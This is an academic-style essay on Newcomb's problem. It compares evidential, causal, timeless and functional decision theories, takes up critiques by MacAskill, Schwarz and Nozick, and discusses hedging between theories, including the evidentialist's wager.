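Yudkowsky's 2010 rules seem to exclude every ordinary causal diagram of Mermin's device. They require a cause or a common cause for each correlation, and they forbid an arrow between two events if a signal at the speed of light couldn't get from one to the other in time. Experimenters can place the detectors far enough apart to rule out an arrow from one detector's setting to the other detector's light. That leaves a common cause in the box. By the Markov condition, the lights must be independent given this cause and the settings. Since the lights always match when the settings are equal, the cause must fix every colour in advance, as a plan does. But plans make the lights match at least a third of the time when the settings differ, and the device's lights then match only a quarter of the time.

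Adding a node for a shared factor, as Yudkowsky did with the number in the envelopes, can give the right frequencies only if that node is also linked to the settings.

Adding a node for the result of a calculation doesn't help explain the correlation either. If both detectors got their colours from the same unknown calculation, its results for the three settings would be a list of three colours, which is just another plan. Entangled particles do resemble the two calculators in one way, because in both cases inspecting each object completely doesn't remove the correlation.

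If the plans are linked to the settings, TDT can give an answer. If the plans depend on the player's reasoning, as in L, she should bet that the lights will differ, because changing her decision changes the plan. If a common cause bypasses her reasoning, as in G, she should bet on a match, as CDT recommends. G is the more plausible form of superdeterminism. The frequencies are the same when experimenters choose the settings at random, so a link through one player's reasoning couldn't explain them.

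The table compares the theories when a correct bet on a match pays $2.50 and the player is sure of the explanation.

| Explanation | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting affects the distant result | Differ | Differ | Differ, if the diagram may include the arrow |
| The settings affect the earlier plan | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| The plan depends on the player's reasoning | Differ | Match | Differ |
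| A common cause bypasses her reasoning | Differ | Match | Match |
| There is a lawlike correlation without a cause | Differ | Disputed | No answer yet |

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that quantum physics "complicates this situation considerably", but that if you have completely observed a variable, outside observations should still tell you nothing more about it. This is true of a light you have seen flash. But before it flashes, under standard quantum mechanics, no local observation would reveal its colour, while the distant light at the same setting would reveal it exactly. The footnote therefore doesn't settle how to draw the diagram.

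He might avoid the problem by appealing to the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch. Ahmed and Caulton concede that the conflict they describe doesn't arise on this view. Yudkowsky's blog post *Bell’s Theorem* uses the many-worlds interpretation, and according to a later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Bell’s Theorem*, the theorem is no problem if worlds can split and no measurement has a single result. But each variable in a TDT diagram has a single value. Saunders (2026) also reports some consensus that many-worlds theory, like ordinary quantum mechanics, violates "outcome independence", the condition that one result carries no further information about the other given the complete earlier state. A TDT agent who believes in many worlds would still need a new kind of diagram.

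One could add a link for lawlike correlations that have no cause, but TDT's decision rule doesn't specify whether choosing an output also changes what is at the other end of such a link. If it does, TDT will follow the observed frequencies, as EDT does. If it doesn't, TDT needs another way to calculate the chance of a match. The same question would arise for a Newcomb player who suspected that a basic law connects choices with boxes, though no known physics contains such a law. If her choice did change what is at the other end of the link, and d were 0.98, a credence of about 0.1% in the law would be enough for her to one-box at the standard payoffs.

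## Should the choice depend on how the predictor works?

A TDT agent can choose differently when facing two predictors with identical records, if one models her reasoning and the other reads a gene whose influence she can't detect. An EDT agent takes one box in both cases. Supporters of each theory therefore need to justify its position on whether the mechanism should affect a player's choice.

### Nozick's challenge

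In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers to say why they follow the dominance argument in the medical cases but reject it in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper later wrote that the two kinds of problem had the same structure.

Nozick was more cautious. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he warned against trying to settle an unclear case by pointing to a similar clear one and asking how they differ. Anyone who argues this way must also explain why one case is clear and the other isn't.

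Yudkowsky answered that the two problems differ by a CDT agent's standards too, since even that agent would resolve in advance to take one box but would see no point in resolving to give up gum.

A causal theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes, because C includes a resolution made before the forecast but not a choice made after it. Yudkowsky and Soares try to connect the two by arguing that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. They report that Burgess and James Joyce, another causal theorist, reject this inference and accept that what is rational can change over time.

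The step also divides the cases differently from TDT. Suppose a predictor fills the box for everyone who has promised to one-box, and most people keep their promises. Promising is profitable, but the forecast doesn't depend on what the player later decides at the boxes, so a TDT agent who cares only about money will break her promise. Or suppose a predictor reads a newborn's DNA and works out how she will reason about the boxes at thirty. She has no chance to commit herself before the prediction, yet TDT recommends one-boxing. Yudkowsky's comparison shows Nozick that there is a difference, but TDT bases its verdicts on whether the forecast depends on the player's reasoning, not on whether she had a chance to make a resolution.

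### Predictors who go by nationality

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most realistic predictors would not run anything like the player's reasoning. A predictor might look only at nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. It might know how the player has chosen before, or have painted the open box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it. FDT would treat the success of these predictors as a mere statistical correlation and recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing motivated the theory.

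Suppose half the players are Scottish and half are English, 80% of Scots and 20% of the English one-box, and the predictor fills the box only for Scots. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and one-boxers find the million four times as often as two-boxers. But a player who knows that she is English and that the predictor goes by nationality knows her box is empty, so she takes both boxes even if she follows EDT.

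EDT and FDT disagree about such a predictor only if the player doesn't know which trait it uses or whether she has that trait. Someone facing an unexplained predictor may well be in this position. However, a flawless record is evidence that the predictor doesn't use a trait as crude as nationality.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, suggested that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. That is probably true of most people's first reaction, but it is hard to see why the English player should leave $1,000 behind once she knows how the predictor works. Demski's reply succeeds, but it means FDT's supporters can no longer claim to defend one-boxing against every reliable predictor.

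Demski adds that even a forecast based on nationality might depend a little on the player's reasoning, because some of her compatriots may reason as she does. Suppose the predictor expects each Scot to do what most earlier Scottish players did. Of those players, 45% one-boxed and 45% two-boxed for reasons of their own, and the other 10% thought about the problem exactly as she does. Whichever choice that way of thinking leads to is then the majority choice, so the predictor fills her box only if it leads to one-boxing. The forecast depends entirely on her reasoning, though the predictor knows nothing about it. If 60% had one-boxed and 30% had two-boxed for their own reasons, the remaining 10% couldn't have changed the majority, and the forecast wouldn't depend on her reasoning at all.

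### Does the verdict change too suddenly?

MacAskill next objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there isn't one. In his first case, a physical process gives people a tendency to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing. In the second case, an agent inspects the process and fills the box if the process is going to make the player one-box. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to switch to one-boxing, and asks why it should matter that the influence now passes through another agent.

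One of his commenters replies that it shouldn't, because the process still causally precedes the player's decision and adding an agent who merely passes on its influence changes nothing. This seems right, since TDT's verdict changes only if whatever fills the box is sensitive to how her reasoning turns out. A machine could be sensitive to that even if a person was not.

MacAskill has a harder version, in which the process gradually becomes more like a predictor through a long series of tiny physical changes. One of those changes must switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. The same commenter compares this to choosing the cheaper of two hotels. If that hotel keeps raising its price by a penny, the guest will eventually switch, but this isn't strange because the hotels are equally good at that point.

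For this reply to work, dependence on the player's reasoning has to come in degrees. Let w be the share of the correlation that runs through her reasoning, so that f₁ − f₂ = wd. The advantage of one-boxing is then

wdM − k.

With d at 0.98 and the standard payoffs, this rises smoothly from −$1,000 when w is 0 to $979,000 when w is 1, passing through zero when w is about 0.1%. Near that point, a tiny change in the process can reverse the verdict but has almost no effect on her expected winnings. Doubt about which processes count has a similar effect, because her credences can change gradually even if the facts don't.

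Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which fits this picture. But their definition requires two systems to compute the same function, a condition that can't be partly met. Nobody has supplied a general way to measure w. The hotel comparison shows that a theory like TDT can avoid implausible jumps, but its supporters have yet to formulate one that does.

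### When do two processes run the same computation?

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which computation a physical process is running. He describes a foreign calculator that displays the same digits as ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines are doing the same calculation if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different ones if they use it as we do. According to MacAskill, nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is correct. A player whose simulation uses unfamiliar symbols would therefore have no definite answer about whether to one-box.

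Another of his commenters answers with a simulation that produces its output in French. If the player's "one box" always goes with "une boîte" in the simulation, she can compare that pair with "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", and she prefers the pair that gets her the million. This deals with differences of notation, because her choice depends on which outputs lead the predictor to fill the box, whatever their labels.

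It doesn't deal with accidental matches. A complicated enough dictionary can translate the states of almost any large system into the steps of almost any computation. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match the player's reasoning under some such translation. The player would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice, which is absurd.

A natural remedy is to require that the match would also have held in other circumstances. If someone had shown the player a new argument or put $900,000 in the open box, a good simulation of her would still have matched her response, but a stretch of economic history that someone matched to her thoughts afterward would not have. This requirement excludes the economy but leaves open how many such variations a predictor has to match, and how closely, so sameness of computation also becomes a matter of degree.

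Demski agrees that a successful account must exclude cases like the economy, and that nobody has one yet. He thinks we need one anyway, because whether an organism is suffering depends on what computation it runs. This argument will persuade only people who already hold that view of the mind. A causal theorist who rejects it can decide how many boxes to take without such an account.

### How to class a predictor who reads character

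To decide whether a predictor who judges character belongs in L or G, we can ask whether the forecast would have been different if the player had the same character but had reached the opposite conclusion about the boxes.

A psychologist who models the player's reasoning passes this test, but one who has only noticed that impulsive people take both boxes doesn't. Many predictors who judge by character would fall in between. Suppose a psychologist has learned only that cautious people usually one-box. If those people did so because of an argument that the player is now working through, then a different conclusion to that argument would have changed their choices and therefore the forecast. Her case then belongs in L, even though the psychologist has never thought about the argument. If a cautious player instead decides for reasons that none of the others considered, her case belongs in G.

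So character reading is a mixture, and w is the share of it that counts as L. If the reader is 90% accurate, d is 0.8. A TDT agent who thinks a tenth of the correlation runs through her reasoning will one-box as long as the open box holds less than $80,000. At the standard payoffs she needs a w of only 0.125%, so she should one-box with almost any character reader whose subjects think before they choose. With $100,000 in the open box she would need 12.5%, and the classification could start to affect her choice.

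### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects, among other things, that an FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible, namely that a function has an output it doesn't have. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the closed box would be both empty and full.

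Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians also reason sensibly about conjectures that nobody has proved or refuted. Demski cites logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. He admits that so far it has only yielded something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities, which would not always distinguish a predictor from a gene. Schwarz's complaint therefore still applies to the theory in its present form.

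Schwarz suggests that the player could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents exist. But she would still need to know which of her traits go with being that kind of agent. If they include having a certain gene or coming from Scotland, she will reason as a naive EDT agent does, so she still faces the question of how the predictor works.

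His other complaint is about how many people the shared function covers. He imagines someone deciding whether to have children, which would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, she would probably not exist. Suppose she values a childless life at 100, life as a miserable parent at 40 and never existing at 0, and is 90% sure that she is right about her father. Having children is then worth 40 to her and not having them only 10, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent would compare 40 with 100, choose not to have children and have a much better life.

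MacAskill gives a starker case, in which a predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box because it forecast that you would pay $100 to take the right-hand one. It has left a note telling you so, and it makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, bomb included, because if your reasoning led you to take that box, there would almost certainly be no bomb in it. Demski replies that complaining about this is like complaining about a bet at excellent odds after losing it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate over such recommendations as an impasse and reports a common suspicion that the two sides are trying to do different things.

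These cases test whether an agent should evaluate her options as if she hadn't yet seen the bomb or noticed that she exists. An agent who first takes account of what she knows, as a TDT agent does, pays the $100 and stays childless. In Newcomb's problem she hasn't seen inside the closed box, so she can reject FDT's advice about bombs and still one-box when the forecast depends on her reasoning.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

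An EDT agent can ignore these difficulties about functions and impossible suppositions. She points out that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, whatever the predictor's method, and asks why two-boxers end up with less if their choice is the rational one.

Lewis answered that the riches were reserved for the irrational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, also discuss an exchange in which Rachel, who has taken both boxes, asks Irene why she left $1,000 behind. Irene replies by asking Rachel why she isn't rich. As Joyce observed, this doesn't answer Rachel's question, and Rachel already knows why she isn't rich. Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that each player can make the other look absurd, but that looking absurd doesn't make a player irrational.

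Causalists have a more substantial answer, which is that the evidentialist has compared the wrong people. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) compares people who walk into rooms containing the same amount of money. Those who take both boxes do better than those who take one, whether the room contains $1,001,000 or only $1,000. Evidentialists tend to walk into rooms with more money, but causalists don't think they deserve credit for that.

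Whether they deserve credit for their better rooms depends on why the rooms are better. We can test this by comparing what players would win on average if they all followed the same rule. Suppose the predictor under L is 99% accurate, and the predictor under G fills the box for the half of the population that has a certain gene.

| | Everyone one-boxes | Everyone two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| L: the forecast follows their reasoning | $990,000 | $11,000 |
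| G: the forecast follows a gene | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Under L, following the one-boxing rule makes people rich. Under G, one-boxers in a mixed population are richer only because most of them have the right gene, and anyone who copies them loses $1,000. An EDT agent who knew that everyone was following the same rule would see no correlation under G and would take both boxes. The taunt was supposed to work whatever the mechanism, but under G it is no better than asking a gum-chewer why she isn't as healthy as people without the gene.

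The table doesn't refute CDT. MacAskill distinguishes which act is right from which procedure is best to follow, and thinks a causal theorist can answer the two questions separately. She can say that it is best to be the sort of person who one-boxes and that two-boxing is the right act. Schwarz similarly notes that an engineer could build CDT agents who resist blackmail out of pride or cooperate because they care about each other. A causal theorist who takes this view still wins only a thousand dollars, because she wasn't the sort of person she thinks it is best to be.

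### Control without causation

A one-boxer might reply that she controls the contents of the box without causing them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two players who reason identically and sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it, and players who follow it get $1,000 each.

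The case is strongest when the players are copies of one deterministic program with identical inputs. If one cooperates, so does the other, which means a player can ensure that her copy cooperates by cooperating herself. No signal passes between them, but her choice settles what her copy does as reliably as most causes settle their effects. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation".

If determinism is compatible with ordinary control, it is also compatible with a program's choice settling what its copy does, even if the copy acted yesterday. In a deterministic world, the past determines whether you will make a sandwich, yet most of us think that is up to you. The objection that a program can't control anything because its earlier state determined its choice would rule out this ordinary control too.

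This is a good argument for cooperating with an exact copy and for one-boxing against a simulation, but it doesn't extend to every correlation. If a player practises with toy money against a predictor that simulates her, the simulation matches her every time, whether she deliberates, changes her mind, or counts the letters in a sentence she has just made up. A predictor that reads a gene carried by half of all newborns can't match her in this way. If she were somehow born a thousand times and resolved to one-box each time, she would still carry the gene in about half of those lives. The correlation holds among people who choose in the usual way but fails when she tries to use it. What she can control in this extended sense therefore depends on how the predictor works.

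Huw Price proposes a broader account of causation. Bourne and Caddick Bourne report that he argues from stories in which people have supernatural knowledge of the future, and that he calls his position "EviCausalism". On this view, what depends causally on an act is sensitive to what the agent has reason to believe will happen. If one-boxing is still evidence of a full box given everything she knows, she should regard her choice as causing the box to be full. EDT and CDT would then no longer conflict.

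The proposal has some appeal when the predictor is unexplained, because the player can judge what her choice is evidence of more easily than she can trace its effects. But under G, if she can't detect the gene's influence, the proposal implies that her choice causes her to have been born with one gene instead of another. It also blurs the difference between a trapdoor and a gene, which she might need. Suppose a friend grabs her hand at the last moment and forces her to take only one box. This would save the million if there is a trapdoor, but would only cost her $1,000 if the predictor relies on a gene. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that a causal theorist can consistently keep two-boxing even in the stories about foreknowledge.

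### Managing the news

Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. FDT also recommends one-boxing, and its formula is like CDT's except that it counts the forecast as something the agent can influence. An FDT agent who one-boxes may be wrong about what she influences, but she isn't choosing an act because it would be good news.

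They offer a different case. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John. He then goes through two rounds in a cell, and in the second he doesn't remember the first. In each round a light flashes. It is red with probability 90% if he is going to be tortured and 10% if he isn't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. He is certain he will decide the same way each time. He now sees a red light.

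If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he pays, his probability of torture is lower, because this may be the second round and the red light may be a meaningless one that he paid for earlier. Isaacs and Levinstein work out a version in which one flash is bright and the other dim, to avoid a dispute about how to reason after memory loss. In that version, the probability falls to about 86.7%. An EDT agent pays if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him, even if he has to pay twice.

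The kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as they torture everyone else, which is half the time. John's dollar gets him only extra red lights, which make each red light less alarming. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar. The tickle defence can't help, since the evidence comes from what he does, not from an inclination he could notice beforehand. An EDT agent could add a rule that she must still approve of her act once she expects to perform it, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would probably change the verdict. But they reject such rules because the rules sometimes forbid every option.

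Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar result with a blackmailer who never lies and predicts perfectly. The blackmailer learns whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and writes to her only if the house is clean and she is going to pay him $1,000, or if it is infested and she isn't. When she gets the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is clean, so an EDT agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose $990 more on average than people who wouldn't.

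The blackmailer models the agent's reasoning, so whether she gets the letter depends on what she decides. A TDT agent has to distinguish things that depend on her reasoning from things that are only correlated with it, such as the termites. An EDT agent who has received the letter does not make this distinction. John's case is worse for EDT, because he knows the whole mechanism and still goes wrong, without any unusual predictor.

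In an example that Yudkowsky takes from a 2004 paper by Weiner, the same mistake can lead to injury. Your friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots without knowing it, and rockets in their heels would lift both them and your friend out. Robots always jump in to help. If 1% of people are robots and 0.1% of humans jump, then 91% of those who jump are robots. An EDT agent who knows nothing else about herself jumps, because jumping would be strong evidence that she has rockets. A TDT agent who decides for herself sees that jumping won't give her rockets, still thinks it 99% likely that she is human, and goes to look for a rope.

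Ignoring the mechanism does protect an EDT agent against a different error. A TDT agent who mistakes a model of her reasoning for a gene test will take both boxes and give up an expected $979,000. If the predictor is reading a gene, the EDT agent's mistake costs her only the $1,000 in the open box. She can lose more when that box holds more. If it holds $900,000, the gene reader is 99% accurate, and she can't detect the gene's influence, she will leave the $900,000 behind because doing so is good news about a gene she was born with.

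## What if one is also unsure which decision theory is right?

After hearing the case against each theory, a player may not know which one to follow. This uncertainty is separate from her uncertainty about the predictor, because she could learn exactly how it works and still wonder whether to act on a correlation that her choice doesn't produce.

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, discuss both doubt about the mechanism and doubt about decision theory. Like Ninan, they think you have a reason to take only the closed box if you can't be confident that your choice has no effect on it. You might lack that confidence if the box were on a distant stage, you could hear someone thumping around underneath, and the predictor also worked as a magician. They also agree with Nozick that absolute confidence in any one principle of choice would be irrational.

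### Nozick's weighted average

Nozick favoured taking both boxes in 1969, but he proposed a compromise in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) and in a lecture available online from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). He noticed that the debate had paid little attention to how much money is in the open box. You should take both boxes even when the open one holds only a dollar if the dominance argument is right, and you should leave the open box even when it holds $900,000 if the evidential argument is right and the predictor is 99% accurate. Nozick thought few people would be comfortable with either choice, and inferred that nobody fully trusts the argument they follow when the open box holds $1,000.

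He therefore gives each act a "decision value", which combines its causal and evidential expected utilities. Let w now be the weight on the evidential value, and let the two weights add up to 1. Then

DV(a) = (1 − w) · CEU(a) + w · EEU(a).

By the causal calculation, one-boxing is worse by k. By the evidential one, it is better by (2r − 1)M − k. Its overall advantage is

w[(2r − 1)M − k] − (1 − w)k = w(2r − 1)M − k,

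so the player should one-box if

w(2r − 1)M > k.

With a 99% accurate predictor, someone who gives EDT and CDT equal weight switches to taking both boxes once the transparent box holds more than $490,000. At the standard payoffs, a weight of just over 0.1% on EDT is enough to favor one-boxing.

This looks like the condition for a causal decision theorist who suspects a trapdoor, c(C) · d · M > k. Someone who gives a trapdoor a 5% chance will switch at $49,000, and so will someone who is certain there is no trapdoor but gives EDT a weight of 5%. But inspecting the boxes could settle the first player's uncertainty and not the second's, because the second player already knows the facts about the boxes and is unsure what they give her reason to do.

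Nozick's observation therefore doesn't show which doubt people have. Ninan's explanation, that they have a lingering doubt about causal influence, also predicts that they will switch. Caution about money might explain why they won't leave $900,000 behind, but it would have to be strong, since an EDT agent whose utility is the square root of her winnings would still one-box. A better test would be to convince people that they know the mechanism and see whether they still switch.

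Nozick also imagines pills that would make you follow one theory for life. If you are going to face many Newcomb problems, the EDT pill will have better effects, so CDT recommends taking it. If you are going to face many cases like the chewing-gum problem, EDT without the tickle defence recommends the CDT pill. According to Sjölander, CDT agents win more on average in Newcomb's problem if ΔM < k, where Δ is how much following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Δ may be close to 1 under L and 0 under G, so choosing a theory by its results again depends on how the predictor works.

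### Weighing EDT against TDT

The same method can combine EDT and TDT. Take the earlier chooser who thinks a hidden common cause is the likeliest explanation, and put $100,000 in the open box. TDT prefers two-boxing by $50,020, and EDT prefers one-boxing by $537,980. If v is the weight on EDT, the two acts are equally good when

v × $537,980 = (1 − v) × $50,020,

which gives v = 50,020/588,000, or about 8.5%. She should one-box even if she finds TDT ten times as convincing as EDT.

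The break-even weight rises with the sum in the open box, reaching 50% at $343,980. It also depends on how well she knows herself. If self-knowledge removes half of the correlation under G, one-boxing's advantage under EDT is only $243,980, and the break-even weight doubles to about 17%.

She may want to include CDT as well. Suppose she gives CDT a weight of 50% and the other two theories 25% each, and self-knowledge removes none of the correlation. Each explanation counts only for the theories under which it matters, so she adds all of her 0.1% credence in C, half of her 5% in L and a quarter of her 60% in G. The total is 17.6%, so she switches to two boxes at $172,480.

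### Weights as credences

Nozick says that his weights measure the "legitimate force" of each principle, not uncertainty about which is correct. MacAskill instead uses the player's credences in the theories, in his thesis *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) and in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016). On his view, one theory may be entirely right, but a player who doesn't know which should average the theories' valuations, weighting each by her credence in that theory.

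MacAskill supports this with two games. In the first, the open box holds a stick of gum, and the closed box may hold a wish that would save a million children. In the second, the open box holds such a wish, and the closed box may hold another wish and a stick of gum. EDT recommends one-boxing in both games, and CDT recommends two-boxing in both. MacAskill finds it clear that you should one-box in the first and two-box in the second, each time following the theory for which more is at stake.

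If you play both games at once, this means taking everything except the gum in the open box. Both theories reject that combination, but it makes sense as a hedge between them. Nozick has to say that it is simply the right choice, which MacAskill thinks misdescribes the situation. MacAskill also complains that Nozick's theory doesn't explain why the weights should have one value rather than another. The second complaint is more serious, since Nozick wanted a theory of the weights and didn't have one.

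Doubt about the mechanism could explain these reactions too. MacAskill replies that he would make the same choices if ten thousand lives replaced each stick of gum. But a causal decision theorist would also make those choices if her credence that her choice controls the closed box were anywhere between about 1% and 99%.

The smokers in the 2016 title come from the smoking version of the gum case, where most of us agree with CDT, and the psychos come from a case where we tend to agree with EDT. In that case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead and is almost sure he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press it. CDT recommends pressing, and most people think he shouldn't. MacAskill explains this by arguing that more is at stake according to EDT when Paul's life is in danger. To test this, he changes the smoking case so that the lesion makes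 people smoke and then burst into flames on their 35th birthday. A woman who turns 35 tomorrow slightly wants a cigarette. MacAskill thinks she shouldn't smoke it, although some causal theorists told him they would. CDT and TDT both recommend smoking, so if she fully accepts that smoking can't hurt her, only some credence in EDT would justify refusing.

MacAskill thinks all this helps CDT. The standard Newcomb problem is a biased test because far more is at stake on EDT than on CDT. The ratio is about 99 to 1 by his own valuation of money, so a 2% credence in EDT is enough for one-boxing. For a fairer test, he puts $10 in the open box and $20 in the closed one, with a perfect predictor. $10 is then at stake on each theory, and he feels almost no inclination to one-box. He begins to feel it when the prize in the closed box is twenty times the sum in the open one, which by Nozick's inequality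 corresponds to a weight of 5% on EDT.

His other argument concerns a player who treats how people choose as evidence about which theory is right, so two-boxing would make her more confident in CDT. Weighting the theories by the credences she would have after each act, which is the evidential way of hedging, can then favour two-boxing even when weighting them by her present credences favours one-boxing. In his example, one-boxers almost always save two million lives and two-boxers one million, so the evidential method foreseeably does worse. This weakens the "why aren't you rich?" argument a little, but it is an objection to a rule for hedging, not to EDT itself.

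### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, use hedging to argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

In their example, the open box contains one dose of a life-saving cure, and the closed box contains ten doses or none. The predictor is 99% reliable. According to EDT, one-boxing saves 9.9 lives on average and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. According to CDT, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing. A player with a 1% credence in EDT should two-box, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. This would change only if the difference under EDT were more than 11.25 times as large.

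Other people can raise the stakes for EDT. The universe is probably very big, and many people elsewhere or in the future may think as she does and face similar problems. Her one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too, and therefore that more of their patients will live. CDT ignores this evidence because she has no influence on them. If her one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point, each adds 0.088 lives to EDT's side, so 1,025 of them are enough. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

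The player must care about strangers' patients as well as her own, so the wager gives someone who only wants money for herself no reason to one-box. The one-point correlation must also remain after she accounts for everything she knows about how she decides. Finally, more people must tend to choose as she does than to choose the opposite. If most chose the opposite, even EDT could recommend two-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if the two groups cancelled out exactly.

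They point out that the wager works for FDT as well, so it doesn't favour EDT over TDT. In the game with $100,000 in the open box, suppose an altruistic player knows that a thousand others run the same computation as she does. A TDT agent counts their winnings too, so both theories' stakes grow by the same factor and the break-even weight on EDT is still 8.5%. But if the thousand others don't share her computation, and each is only one percentage point more likely to one-box if she does, EDT's stakes become eleven times as large while TDT's stay the same, and the break-even weight falls to about 0.84%.

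### Comparing value across theories

These calculations assume that a life or a dollar counts equally in each theory. The assumption is hard to justify for rival moral theories, which may disagree about what is valuable. MacAskill and colleagues think it is much safer for decision theories, because EDT and CDT both take the agent's values as given and disagree only about which probabilities to use. The same is true of TDT.

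One could object that this common scale unfairly favors EDT, much as a similar scale would favor total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, over average utilitarianism. The two views have the same stakes in a world with one person. If we use that world to set the scale, the total view has a million times as much at stake as the average view in a world of a million people, so it nearly always wins.

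MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which a player gives her winnings to charity and has an evil twin. The open box contains $10,000, and the closed box may contain $20,000. The twin makes the same choice for half the money and gives it to an "anti-charity" that undoes the charity's work. CDT still favours two-boxing by $10,000, but EDT's margin for one-boxing falls from $9,600 to $4,800. The common scale can therefore favour CDT. But they think such cases are rare, so in practice EDT still gains influence just because it counts more people.

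One alternative is to scale the theories so that each has the same amount at stake in every choice. With only two acts to choose from, one would then always follow the more credible theory, even if only a stick of gum were at stake according to that theory and a million lives according to the other.

Some cases can be decided without a common scale for comparing the theories' values. If the open box holds $980,000 and the predictor is 99% accurate, EDT rates both choices equally and CDT strongly favors two-boxing, so it seems right to two-box even with 90% credence in EDT. If the open box is empty, CDT rates both choices equally and EDT favors one-boxing, so we should one-box even with 90% credence in CDT. Doubt about the theories can therefore matter, but it doesn't follow that we can average their values.

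### Fanaticism and regress

If the universe is infinite, any credence in EDT above zero may be enough for the wager to work. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that compares the expected value of two acts within larger and larger regions around the player. As the region grows, the stakes grow without limit under EDT but stay the same under CDT, so EDT's stakes eventually outweigh CDT's, however small her credence in EDT. This looks fanatical, since she would be acting on a theory she hardly believes.

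The finite version is less extreme, because it can work with a credence of 1%. The rule for infinite worlds can also rank two worlds differently just because the same people, equally well off, are in different places, which is a serious problem. MacAskill and colleagues reply that avoiding this problem probably means accepting that many infinite worlds can't be compared at all. That may be a reason to keep the rule, but it doesn't make the result less fanatical. Ignoring very small credences would make it less fanatical, but it raises the same difficulties as it did for Pascal's mugging.

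A forum post, *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives...*, tries to block the wager by giving EDT no credence. It argues that one clear mistake in a fair problem is enough to rule out a theory, and uses the blackmailer who writes about termites as its example. A commenter worries that this standard could rule out every decision theory, which seems right, because EDT's rivals also give advice that looks wrong in some cases, such as FDT's advice to take the box with the bomb.

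Hedging also leads to a regress. Nozick asks in a footnote what to do if you aren't fully confident in the weighted average either. You could add another principle for combining theories, but you might doubt that one too. MacAskill replies that ordinary decision theory would be equally arbitrary if it accounted for doubts about facts but ignored doubts about principles. He adds that rival ways of hedging nearly always agree, so you can usually stop after a step or two.

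The recommendations at different levels don't always agree. MacAskill describes a player who gives most of her credence to a risk-neutral rule and the rest to a cautious one. When she uses these rules to settle her doubt about the same two rules one level down, the recommended act changes, and it changes again at every further level. He accepts that in such a case there may be no fact about which act is most rational. MacAskill and colleagues leave the regress unsolved and argue only that an altruist should usually follow EDT if she ought to hedge at all.
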